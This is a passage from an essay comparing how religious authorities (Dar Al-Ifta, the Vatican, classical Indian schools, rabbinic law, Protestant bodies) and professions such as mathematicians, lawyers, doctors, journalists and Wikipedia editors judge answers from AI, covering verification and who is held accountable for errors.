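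Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta is more permissive about copies and recitations of the Quran than about interpretations. *The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic Mushafs* permits electronic copies and recitations made with AI, and calls them praiseworthy if they help people memorise and recite the text. The authorities responsible for verifying copies and recitations must first review and approve them. The difference is probably that experts can compare a copy with the accepted text letter by letter, and a recitation with strict rules of pronunciation, but have no comparable standard for checking an interpretation. The stakes can't explain it, because mistakes in the most sacred text in Islam would also be serious.

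### AI as the mufti's assistant

In August 2025, delegates from more than eighty countries met in Cairo to discuss how to train muftis for AI. Their recommendations, which Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta published in *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*, include adding AI skills to muftis' training and developing AI tools that give people access to sound fatwas in many languages. The delegates also recommended warning the public against seeking answers from AI applications "not subject to review and evaluation", which does not rule out applications that scholars have reviewed. ʿAyyad had already described AI in *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) as an assistant to scholarly thought and not a replacement for it.

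In *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, al-Sharif (2026), a researcher at Jordan's fatwa department, says muftis may use AI to gather the opinions of earlier jurists, index evidence, clarify what is in dispute and search past fatwas. They must review everything it produces, avoid using it on major new problems except to understand the facts, and tell the questioner that AI was only a tool. They may not pass on a ruling they do not understand. They bear full religious responsibility for the fatwa, and nobody may attribute it to the AI.

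A mufti would be responsible for the AI's work much as Boyle was for his assistants' work. But a mufti who receives two hundred questions a day and a plausible draft for each may sign the drafts without much thought, and al-Sharif's rules protect the public only if muftis review the drafts carefully. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* makes the same distinction between supporting a mufti's research and taking over the mufti's role.

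Other Muslim scholars and institutions have emphasized different issues. An Arabic paper in Qatar University's repository, *دور تقنية (4-ChatGPT) في صناعة الفتوى* ("The Role of ChatGPT-4 in Making Fatwas"), concluded that the system could not act as a mufti, chiefly because its inputs were insufficient and its Arabic content weak. Developers can fix both faults, and the paper recommended partnerships to build a companion program for fatwas and Islamic studies. In Doha in 2025, a council of jurists adopted Resolution 258 of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy. The resolution permits AI by default under six conditions, including honesty, proper documentation and transparency, but does not mention fatwas. It also recommends a study of whether AI should have legal personality, though a legal person such as a company can be sued without being accountable to God.

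Governments have experimented too. Pimentel's *Chat GPMufti* describes a "Virtual Ifta'" programme that Dubai started in 2019 and dropped within two years, and a partnership between Iran's Qom Seminary and a local AI research centre. Leading Iranian clerics have said publicly that AI can help with fatwas, though as one more tool for religious leaders. Their Shia tradition also has a strict rule about who has the standing to guide believers. Most of its jurists hold that a believer choosing a jurist to follow must choose a living one. Accuracy cannot be the whole reason for this rule, because a jurist's books don't become less accurate when he dies.

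None of these texts shows what Muslims do in practice. The person who wrote to Dar Al-Ifta had already been asking AI for rulings and may have continued.

### Catholic teaching authority

Catholics believe that the bishops, as successors of the apostles and in union with the pope, have authority to teach on faith and morals, called the magisterium. In narrowly defined circumstances the church considers its teaching infallible, meaning that God guarantees it is free from error, but it does not claim this for most of what popes and bishops write. The Second Vatican Council still asked Catholics to give the pope's ordinary teaching "religious submission of mind and will". In its 1990 instruction *Donum Veritatis*, the Vatican's doctrinal office conceded that some past interventions on prudential matters had been deficient, but it still expected theologians to start out willing to accept such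 interventions. A teacher's office therefore gives Catholics a reason to accept his teaching even when they know he could be mistaken.

The form of a document matters for the same reason. According to Catholic Outlook's commentary *Magnifica Humanitas*, two Vatican departments jointly published *Antiqua et Nova*, a 117-paragraph note on artificial and human intelligence, in January 2025. Pope Leo XIV then issued an encyclical, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. The commentary says that moving from a departmental note to a papal encyclical gives the teaching the full weight of the church's social doctrine. An identical paragraph written by a chatbot would have none of that weight.

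*Antiqua et Nova* based its main distinction on what a human being is. It argued that intelligence in the fullest sense includes a moral and spiritual openness to truth, and that no algorithm, however sophisticated, can replace human discernment. It also held people responsible for decisions they reach with AI. In a passage about idolatry, the note cited the Psalms on idols that have mouths but do not speak, and warned that AI might be more seductive because it does speak, or seems to, a problem that better answers would make worse.

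The pope signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour, and the Holy See Press Office (2026) announced it on 25 May. Paragraphs 98 to 109 cover the apparent objectivity of AI systems, accountability, and the part communities should play in oversight.

The first of these is a warning about how people judge a source. A machine's training text and its owner's instructions can slant what it produces, but people may be tempted to think it must be impartial because it has no career, family or party. Greater accuracy would not remove this concern and might strengthen the temptation, since people have less reason to look for a slant in a source that is usually right.

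Accountability is a matter of standing, and community oversight is partly a way to improve a system's track record, because people who live with its mistakes are often the first to notice them. Catholic social teaching gives another reason to involve these people in its principle of subsidiarity, which *Antiqua et Nova* applied to AI. The principle holds that larger institutions should not take over decisions that smaller communities can make. On this view, a parish or village would have a right to a say even if a distant regulator could check the system just as well.

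The encyclical is a work of social teaching, not a ruling on whether a Catholic may ask a chatbot about fasting in Lent. Catholics have already disagreed about such uses. In April 2024 the American organisation Catholic Answers presented its chatbot as a priest called Father Justin. Within days, critics persuaded it to remove the title and clerical collar, but the chatbot's purpose stayed the same. It is also uncertain how much official teaching influences ordinary Catholics. A great many use artificial contraception, although Paul VI rejected it in the 1968 encyclical *Humanae Vitae*.

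### The Indian dispute over verbal testimony

Classical Indian philosophers usually judged a belief by where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* describes mainstream theories as being about "pedigree", meaning the processes that generate knowledge. The main candidates for such a process (pramana) are perception, inference and testimony (shabda, literally "word"). Indian Philosophy Blog's *Some thoughts on the terms sabda and testimony* (2017) points out that "testimony" suggests one person deliberately teaching another, whereas shabda also covers information people pick up in conversation without either side thinking about it. Most exchanges with a chatbot are of this casual kind.

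Indian philosophical schools disagreed about whether shabda (testimony) is an independent source of knowledge. The Nyaya and Mimamsa schools held that it is, while the Vaisheshika school and Buddhist epistemologists reduced it to another source, typically inference. Freschi (2017), in *There is only “Philosophy”*, compares this disagreement with the modern dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists.

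For Nyaya, testimony is the instruction of an apta, a trustworthy person who knows the truth and communicates it correctly. Vatsyayana, who wrote the earliest surviving commentary on the school's founding text, said this definition applies equally to sages, respectable members of his own society and foreigners. So trustworthiness does not depend on rank. Picascia, in *Our epistemic dependence on others*, says that on the Nyaya account a hearer can acquire knowledge from such a speaker automatically, whereas the Buddhists thought this took more work and happened less often.

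Nyaya philosophers did use track records to defend scripture. Their founding text compares the authority of the Veda, the oldest Hindu scriptures, with that of medicine. Patients can find out whether a remedy works, and if the people who taught the remedies proved trustworthy about them, others may also believe what they taught about rewards after death, which nobody can check. Magnus calls this method calibration. It fails if the source is right only about what its hearers can test.

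Vaisheshika philosophers held instead that hearers learn from testimony by inference. The hearer infers the speaker's idea from the words, as one infers fire from smoke, and then infers the fact from the speaker's reliability. The text that Śrīdhara comments on in *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali* holds that even scripture depends on the authority of its speaker. It argues that the Veda must have had a speaker because composing a sentence takes intelligence. Critics replied that when people look into their own minds, understanding a sentence does not feel like drawing an inference.

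The Vaisheshika argument resembles the first step in Burge's, in which an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. Chatbots challenge both arguments. A Vaisheshika philosopher could say that a chatbot's sentences indicate the minds of the people whose writing it was trained on, or that the old rule about sentences now has exceptions. Either way, the hearer could not rely on the inference that works for people and would need a new one about a different kind of cause.

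A Nyaya philosopher would have to decide whether a chatbot can be an apta (a trustworthy speaker). It may produce correct statements, but people dispute whether it knows anything or wants to communicate it. In the seventeenth century, the Nyaya philosopher Vishvanatha considered a roughly similar speaker, the parrot. He thought that understanding a sentence depends on grasping an intention behind it, so he attributed a parrot's true sentences to God's intention and its false ones to the trainer's.

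The Mimamsa school specialised in interpreting the Veda and defending its authority. Its members held that a belief counts as knowledge until a later experience contradicts it or the believer discovers a defect in its source. For human speech, the usual defects are ignorance and dishonesty. Its members also held that the Veda has always existed, so it has no author whose defects could affect it. Perception cannot contradict it either, because it mainly tells people what they ought to do, and nobody can see or hear a duty.

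The other schools also worried about authors' defects. Nagin J. Shah notes in *Indian Philosophy* that Nyaya and Vaisheshika thinkers named God as the author of the Veda, because God knows things as they are and is free from attachment and hatred. Jains and Buddhists attributed their scriptures to masters who had overcome such failings. Even if a chatbot's answer is said to have no author, it would not be free of authors' defects by Mimamsa's own standards, because it has a beginning and is made from the writing of countless fallible people.

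Hindus and Buddhists have no central body that could issue a ruling on AI binding on all of them, so teachers and sects can reach their own conclusions, drawing on several positions from the old dispute. A follower of Nyaya could ask who or what is responsible for the answer, and a Buddhist epistemologist could ask what the answer is evidence of. A Mimamsa scholar would not accept any machine or human being as an independent source on religious duty.

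### Witnesses and rulings in Jewish law

Jewish law separates the right to give evidence from the likelihood of telling the truth. A rabbinical court generally needs two witnesses, neither of whom may be a close relative of the parties. According to the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, relatives are barred by divine decree and not because they might lie, so no record of truthfulness could overcome the rule. Even Moses and Aaron, whose honesty nobody would have doubted, could not have testified for their father-in-law.

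The rules are looser outside the courtroom. One person's word is usually enough to establish that food is kosher. The Talmud also allows Jews to rely on a gentile cook to taste a dish for a forbidden flavour, and later authorities explained that a professional would not risk his reputation by lying. A gentile's casual remark that a man has died can free the man's wife to remarry, as long as the speaker was not trying to give evidence. In these cases a lack of formal standing does not matter much, because the circumstances make a lie unlikely. These circumstances do not fit a chatbot well, because it has no reputation of its own at stake and mostly answers questions rather than making casual remarks.

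Issuing a ruling is different from reporting a fact. In a Talmudic story, Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with his colleagues about whether a certain oven could become ritually impure. A carob tree moved and a stream ran backwards in his support, and finally a heavenly voice announced that the law always agreed with him. Rabbi Joshua replied with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven", and the majority's view stood. The rabbis did not let the heavenly voice decide, even though it was presumably always right. On this reading, no improvement in accuracy could entitle an AI to settle Jewish law. But the Talmud elsewhere reports that a heavenly voice settled a long dispute in favour of the school of Hillel, and medieval commentators had to explain why the rabbis accepted it in that case.

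Rabbis also argued about people who know the texts without understanding them. In the Talmudic period, professional reciters memorised enormous amounts of law, and other scholars consulted them almost as we consult books. One passage compares such a reciter to a Persian priest mumbling words he does not understand, and another accuses reciters who issue rulings from what they have memorised of destroying the world. Critics feared that someone with a perfect memory would apply a rule to a case it did not fit. Dar Al-Ifta's complaint about customs and circumstances is similar, and the models that gave the textbook answer to a riddle that researchers had changed made a similar mistake.

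Joseph ibn Migash, a twelfth-century authority in Spain, preferred someone who ruled from the collected decisions of earlier authorities, even without being able to follow the Talmudic reasoning, to someone who wrongly thought he could work out the law from the Talmud. By extension, a chatbot that accurately reported published decisions might be safer than an overconfident rabbi, though ibn Migash was comparing human judges and did not consider whether a machine could be one.

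Modern rabbinic responses to AI differ by movement. In 2019 the American Conservative movement's law committee approved *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, which considered among other things whether a machine can fulfil religious obligations for a Jew. An ancient rule makes that difficult, since only someone who has an obligation can discharge it for others, so a blessing can be recited perfectly and still not count. In April 2023 rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community in New York State banned their followers from using AI at all. They feared the unrestricted material it could expose people to, and more accurate answers might have increased that concern.

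### Protestants and the right to check

The Protestant Reformation began partly as an objection to the record of popes and councils. At the Diet of Worms in 1521, Martin Luther refused to accept their authority alone because they had often erred and contradicted one another. He would change his mind only if scripture or plain reason convinced him. The Westminster Confession, which English and Scottish Presbyterians drew up in the 1640s, says that church councils may err and that many have. It exempts scripture, whose authority it attributes to God as its author rather than to the testimony of any person or church.

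In principle this makes it easier to use a chatbot. Protestants are used to treating sermons and commentaries as fallible help, and often cite the people of Berea in the Book of Acts, who searched the scriptures to see whether what Paul told them was true. A believer can check a chatbot's answers against scripture just as the Bereans checked an apostle's teaching. How well this works depends on how much scripture the believer knows, because someone who checks an answer only against passages the chatbot suggested is still relying on the chatbot to select the evidence.

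Many Protestants also have rules about who may teach. The Augsburg Confession, the main Lutheran statement of faith, reserves public teaching and administering the sacraments for people the church has properly called. A Lutheran could therefore consult a chatbot at home but object to one in the pulpit, even if he thought it equally accurate in both places. Baptists largely let each congregation decide who may teach.

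In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. It welcomed AI as an aid to human reasoning, even in moral decisions, and accepted that AI can process data better than humans. But it said that people cannot hand over their moral responsibility to "any form of AI that will ever be created", because God will judge only human beings. Unlike Dar Al-Ifta's remark about current applications, this position also covers future AI, so a better model would not change it.

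The denomination's 2023 resolution on AI asked users to be honest and transparent. Like all its resolutions, it does not bind local churches. In May 2025, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to President Trump about AI, but their main concern was keeping powerful systems under human control. Neither document is much help to a pastor deciding whether to trust a chatbot's account of a Greek verb.

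## What mathematicians, doctors, lawyers, journalists and Wikipedia editors accept from AI

Like the pastor, who could look up the Greek verb in a dictionary, mathematicians, doctors, lawyers, journalists and Wikipedia editors have ways to check what AI tells them. Much of what they have written about AI concerns who must do the checking and who is responsible for mistakes. People would presumably care less about the source of a statement when they can check it quickly and conclusively. Comparing these five communities is one way to test this, because mathematicians can check some proofs almost perfectly, while a doctor may never learn whether a piece of advice was good. Official rules are only partial evidence, since members may privately trust AI more or less than the rules allow.

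### How Lean lets mathematicians ignore the author

In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. A journal's twelve referees spent years on it and were still only 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team then rewrote the proof in a form that computers could check line by line, and finished in 2014.

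Lean is now the best-known program for such work. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first defines a number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. If the two numbers are *i* + *i* and *j* + *j*, the proof must show that their sum is also a whole number added to itself. It supplies *i* + *j* as that number, with a derivation that (*i* + *i*) + (*j* + *j*) equals (*i* + *j*) + (*i* + *j*). Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks each step of the derivation in the same way whether a professor or a language model suggested *i* + *j*.

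Proofs of research theorems are much longer, but the kernel checks them the same way. If the software that proposed a step made a mistake, the kernel rejects the step. Readers still have to trust the kernel, but experts can inspect it, and several people have written separate programs that recheck the proofs. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a theorem, which shows whether the author left any step unproved. A Lean user can therefore check a proof without assessing who or what produced it, but a hadith critic has to examine each transmitter because nobody can check the report itself.

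Even famous mathematicians have found computer proof-checking useful. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked Lean users to check a theorem of his because he was not completely sure of the proof, although a reputation like his is normally excellent evidence that a proof is correct. They finished the check in 2022.

Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. By convention, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean. The conditions in a statement can also contradict each other. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes to serve as counterexamples. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved in Lean a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians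 then noticed that the problem existed in two versions, and that Aristotle had settled the easier one.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) identifies the translation between human concepts and computer code as the weak point of formal proofs. Checking a statement is usually far less work than refereeing a proof, since the statement may take up a page and the proof thousands. But the check requires someone who knows the subject, and everyone else has to trust that person's judgment.

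### Correct proofs that mathematicians still objected to

Abrishami found that the share of new math papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Some of the increase may reflect greater openness, because the Leiden Declaration asked mathematicians in June to disclose the tools they used.

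*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao and Scholze. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians would spend years simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies rushing to announce results will neglect this work, fail to credit earlier authors properly, and break the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians.

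Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. Someone who holds this view can fully believe an AI system's theorem and still think that little mathematics has been done. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, which is less about the system's qualifications than about what the community wants from its members' work once everyone agrees that the result is true.

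More than 7,000 people signed within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that the idea of a valid proof has changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though it runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. András Juhász of Oxford argued in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but should not leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Juhász and the medallists both value understanding but disagree about whether fast solutions threaten it, and it is too early to know.

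A dispute at the California Institute of Technology concerned the same issue. Students there planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems, and several thousand people signed a letter against it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Tao and a Caltech professor brought together the two sides, which agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead. One existing proof on the organisers' list fills more than 250 pages. Nobody doubts these theorems, so a new proof is valuable mainly if it is easier to understand.

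Authorship has been harder to settle. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, makes human authors solely responsible for correctness and citations and asks mathematicians not to credit automated systems. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. OpenAI nevertheless listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem. When the blog named the employees who had prompted the system and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Listing only a company gives readers no person to ask about a step in the proof, even though the company can still be sued or embarrassed.

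Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, applies the publishers' reasoning to systems that carry out research independently. He argues that nobody can hold such a system morally responsible for its contributions, however capable it is. Michael Harris, one of the mathematicians who drafted the Leiden Declaration, defends the declaration's rule that authors must be human as a political position. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, he says the rule doesn't follow logically from the concept of an author. He was answering mathematicians who had refused to sign because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof sometimes deserves authorship of it.

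### The conference that asks for a video

For its 2027 meeting, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use language models if they disclose any substantial use. All listed authors must be human and take responsibility for the paper. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears on screen and explains the work. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk.

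Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may not use the video to correct an error or supply a proof missing from the paper. The video therefore has no role in establishing that the theorem is true. Yet reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits, so a correct and important proof could be rejected because its authors cannot explain it.

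In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee gives mostly practical reasons. It says that AI has made it possible to solve an important problem without understanding it, and that a talk is not much use if the speaker cannot answer basic questions. The committee was also worried about the number of papers. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and it expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, so it limited each author to five. STOC still lists 1,665 submissions. Requiring a video is thus partly a way to ration reviewers' time. Authors must also give their names, and the committee's first reason is that they should be willing to stand behind their work.

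The conference has meanwhile given AI a larger part in reviewing. The previous year, STOC offered authors an optional review by a tool built on Google's Gemini model and did not show the results to the programme committee. Reviewers for 2027 may use language models if the authors consent, though committee members and reviewers remain responsible for every decision.

### Courts and the lawyer's signature

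In 2023, two lawyers relied on court decisions invented by ChatGPT in a brief for Roberto Mata, who said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. The airline's lawyers could not find several of the decisions, and neither could the judge, P. Kevin Castel. He fined Mata's lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Castel punished them for failing to check, and for standing by the cases after the court had questioned them, but he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

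He did not need a new rule, because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covers this. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. A lawyer may take a citation from a colleague, a student or a chatbot, but the court will hold the lawyer responsible for it, much as a doctor is responsible for a prescription they sign.

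Some judges wanted more safeguards, including Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas. In 2023 he began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human had checked what it drafted. His reasons were that AI systems make things up and that they have sworn no oath, and so are "unbound by any sense of duty, honor, or justice". Better models might make up less, but they would still have sworn no oath. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a similar certificate, but decided in 2024 to rely on existing rules. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion of July 2024 likewise applied existing duties of competence, candour and supervision to AI, and held that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

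A lawyer can check whether a decision exists in perhaps a minute, though reading it to see whether it supports the argument takes longer. People still skip the first check. In a case that the High Court in London considered in June 2025, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 decisions cited, 18 did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, and warned that the most serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or referral to the police.

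Judges can miss AI errors too. Michael Wilner, a retired judge supervising part of a California insurance case, wrote in 2025 that he had found a brief persuasive until he looked up the decisions it cited and discovered that some were invented. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. That July, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring anyone, removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the bar. The same month, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew orders of their own that contained AI errors. They told the Senate that an intern and a law clerk had used chatbots and that the drafts had been issued before the usual review.

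Machine output offered as evidence raises a different problem. Human witnesses normally take an oath and face cross-examination, and the rule against hearsay keeps out many statements by people who do neither. But under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement, so courts generally treat machine output as outside the rule. This causes little trouble with a thermometer reading, but an AI system can give the kind of opinion that otherwise only a qualified expert could give, and a lawyer could present it without an expert to question.

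A federal advisory committee proposed to close this gap with Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which includes sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Comments closed in February 2026, but the rule cannot take effect before December 2027 because the Supreme Court and Congress must both have time to consider it. The proposal would replace oath and cross-examination with evidence of reliability, much as a reductionist would recommend.

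In a 2024 New York dispute over a family trust, an expert witness used Microsoft's Copilot to check his estimate of the losses. Judge Jonathan Schopf entered a simple version of the calculation into Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers, between about $948,000 and $951,000. Schopf thought even this small variation cast doubt on the tool, and ruled that lawyers must tell the court before offering evidence generated by AI.

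### Doctors and the patient in front of them

A hospital doctor can look up part of the answer to a question about an antibiotic in a dosing guide, but much of her other work can't be checked this way. If she asks a chatbot whether a patient's chest pain needs urgent investigation and the patient recovers, she can't tell whether the advice was good or the patient was lucky. Only a study of many patients could distinguish good advice from luck, so the profession checks the tool first and then the individual answer.

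In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance on the first stage. Under it, hospitals should look for evidence that a tool works on patients like theirs, keep monitoring it after installation, and report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn of them. On Goldberg's account, such monitoring would let a doctor take comfort from having heard of no mistakes. The guidance is voluntary, however, and doesn't help a doctor who uses a general chatbot on her own phone.

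Doctors are still responsible for judging each answer AI gives them. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, said in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations. The UK's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. In June 2025 the American Medical Association called for clinical AI tools to explain their outputs in terms that doctors can interpret and act on, and for an independent body, rather than the developer, to judge whether they do.

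A 2016 American statute exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The rationale for the exemption is that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation does not have to trust the software. This works well when software quotes a dosing guide, but badly if the displayed reasons did not produce the answer or if a busy doctor never reads them.

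AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes. NHS England's guidance of April 2025 expects clinicians to review the notes before they enter the patient's record. The doctor is well placed to do this because she was in the room, but she can quickly lose the means to check the notes. Some products delete the recording to protect privacy, so if she reviews fifteen fluent summaries that evening, she has only her memory of the consultations to compare them with.

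### Newsrooms and unvetted material

Since August 2023 the Associated Press has told its journalists to treat generative AI output as "unvetted source material". They must apply the same judgement and sourcing standards to it as to an anonymous tip. A reporter who confirms a tip elsewhere no longer has to rely on the person who sent it. Other newsrooms restrict AI use by task. According to the news site Semafor, The New York Times told its staff in February 2025 that they could use approved AI tools to suggest headlines, summaries and edits, but not to draft or substantially revise an article.

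In a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. The assistants have since changed, so the figures are a poor guide to current versions, but they help explain why editors would not publish such answers unchecked.

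Quotations are among the easiest things for journalists to verify, since they can usually contact the person quoted. But in February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a real software developer. The site's policy already barred publishing unlabelled AI-generated material. Earlier, in May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer reading list on which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. A freelance writer had produced the list with AI for a syndication company. The newspaper's own journalists had no part in it, but readers blamed the Sun-Times because its name was on the front.

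Journalists sometimes use union contracts to make their employers keep human oversight of AI. Politico published live AI summaries of political events in 2024, and its journalists' union complained. In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its contract with the journalists, which promised them notice of new AI tools and required human oversight when AI was used to gather news.

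### Wikipedia's rule about sources

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, usually without giving a real name, so readers cannot judge an article by its authors. Editors therefore follow a rule called verifiability. If someone is likely to challenge a statement, readers must be able to check it against a reliable published source, generally one with a reputation for fact-checking. An editor's personal knowledge doesn't count, even if the editor is a professor and is right. Like Lean, the rule lets a community accept text without trusting its author, but a person has to do the checking.

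Chatbots undermine this system because they can invent sources as well as statements. Notabilias' *Footnotes that point to nothing* (2026), from a company that advises people on Wikipedia submissions, describes an article with eleven neatly formatted references, three of which did not exist. Invented references are harder to notice than missing ones because they look complete until somebody searches for them.

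In August 2025 English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete some AI-generated pages without the usual week of discussion if the text contained clear signs that nobody had reviewed it, such as references to non-existent works. In March 2026 they voted 44 to 2 to stop editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, according to Notabilias' *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026). Editors may still use a model to help with translation, or to correct their own prose as long as the model adds no content. Whoever adds text known to come from a model must show that it complies with the rules.

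Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that translators must know both languages and check the result carefully, and that the person who adds the material is ultimately responsible for it. Editors may also ask a chatbot to find sources, which is a sensible exception because an editor who reads a suggested source no longer has to trust the chatbot.

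The stated reason for the English rule is that text from language models often breaks Wikipedia's core policies, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, also cited the models' errors in June 2026. In Kitson (2026), *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, he acknowledges that newer models invent less but says the problem is still "very, very bad". He could imagine AI agents alerting editors to news they would otherwise miss.

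By October, IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) was presenting the ban differently, as a way to protect a "purely human-written corpus". A more accurate chatbot would satisfy Wales's objection, but its text would still not be human-written. Editors who agreed on the ban while models were unreliable may disagree about it when the models improve.

### How much the quality of the check explains

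The table compares what each community officially expects when someone uses AI.

| Community | What someone must check | Who checks | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with Lean | The proof, and whether the formal statement means what it should | Lean checks the proof and people check the statement | The human authors |
| Law | Whether each cited decision exists and supports the argument | The lawyer who signs | The lawyer, by fines or professional discipline |
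| Medicine | Whether the tool works, and whether its advice suits this patient | The hospital, then the doctor | The doctor, and sometimes the hospital |
| Journalism | Facts, quotations and sources | The reporter and editors | The news organisation |
| Wikipedia | Whether a reliable source supports the text | The editor who adds it, then any reader | That editor, who can lose the right to edit |

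Mathematics and medicine fit the expectation that the source of an answer matters less when the answer can be checked well. Mathematicians will believe a formally checked theorem from any source once someone competent has read the statement. Hospitals want a great deal of evidence about a tool because their doctors cannot verify most of its individual answers.

Wikipedia fits this pattern less well. Looking up a reference is quick and often decisive, yet Wikipedia has the strictest rule of the five about who may write the text. This is probably because the effort of checking matters only relative to the effort of producing the text. If a chatbot writes an article with twenty references in one minute, and a volunteer needs three minutes to look up each, then checking that minute of output takes an hour of unpaid work. Lean avoids this imbalance because a machine does the checking too. STOC's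 committee faced the same imbalance as Wikipedia, since reviewers have to decide whether a paper is interesting as well as correct, and it also responded with rules about authors.

Courts can check AI output as easily as Wikipedia can, but they mostly allow AI drafting. They can do this because they know who signed the brief and can make that person pay for the wasted time, whereas Wikipedia cannot fine an anonymous volunteer. So a community can tolerate an untrustworthy source either because it can check the output easily or because it can punish whoever passes it on. Punishment is less dependable, since lawyers have kept citing nonexistent cases despite the fines.

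The other half of the hypothesis, that rules about accountability persist even where checking is perfect, has good support. Mathematicians have the best way to check results and still insist on human authors. Some communities have reconsidered their rules recently, which suggests that the rules are not just left over from 2023, when chatbots were much worse. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, announced that a computing conference on fairness and accountability was dropping its ban on text written by language models, but keeping the rule that AI cannot be an author and that humans remain fully responsible for the work.

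Mathematics is an imperfect test, though, because Lean checks only part of a paper. A human author also answers for the meaning of the formal statement, the credit given to earlier work and the explanation of why the result matters. Some of the demand for accountability could therefore come from wanting someone to catch the errors that Lean misses, and it might weaken if AI systems became reliable at those tasks too. That would not affect Pennock's argument about moral responsibility. Some mathematicians would sometimes name an AI system as an author, which shows that even people who accept the same theorems because of the same nearly perfect check can disagree about whether a human has to answer for them.

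## What surveys find about trust by religion, age, occupation and country

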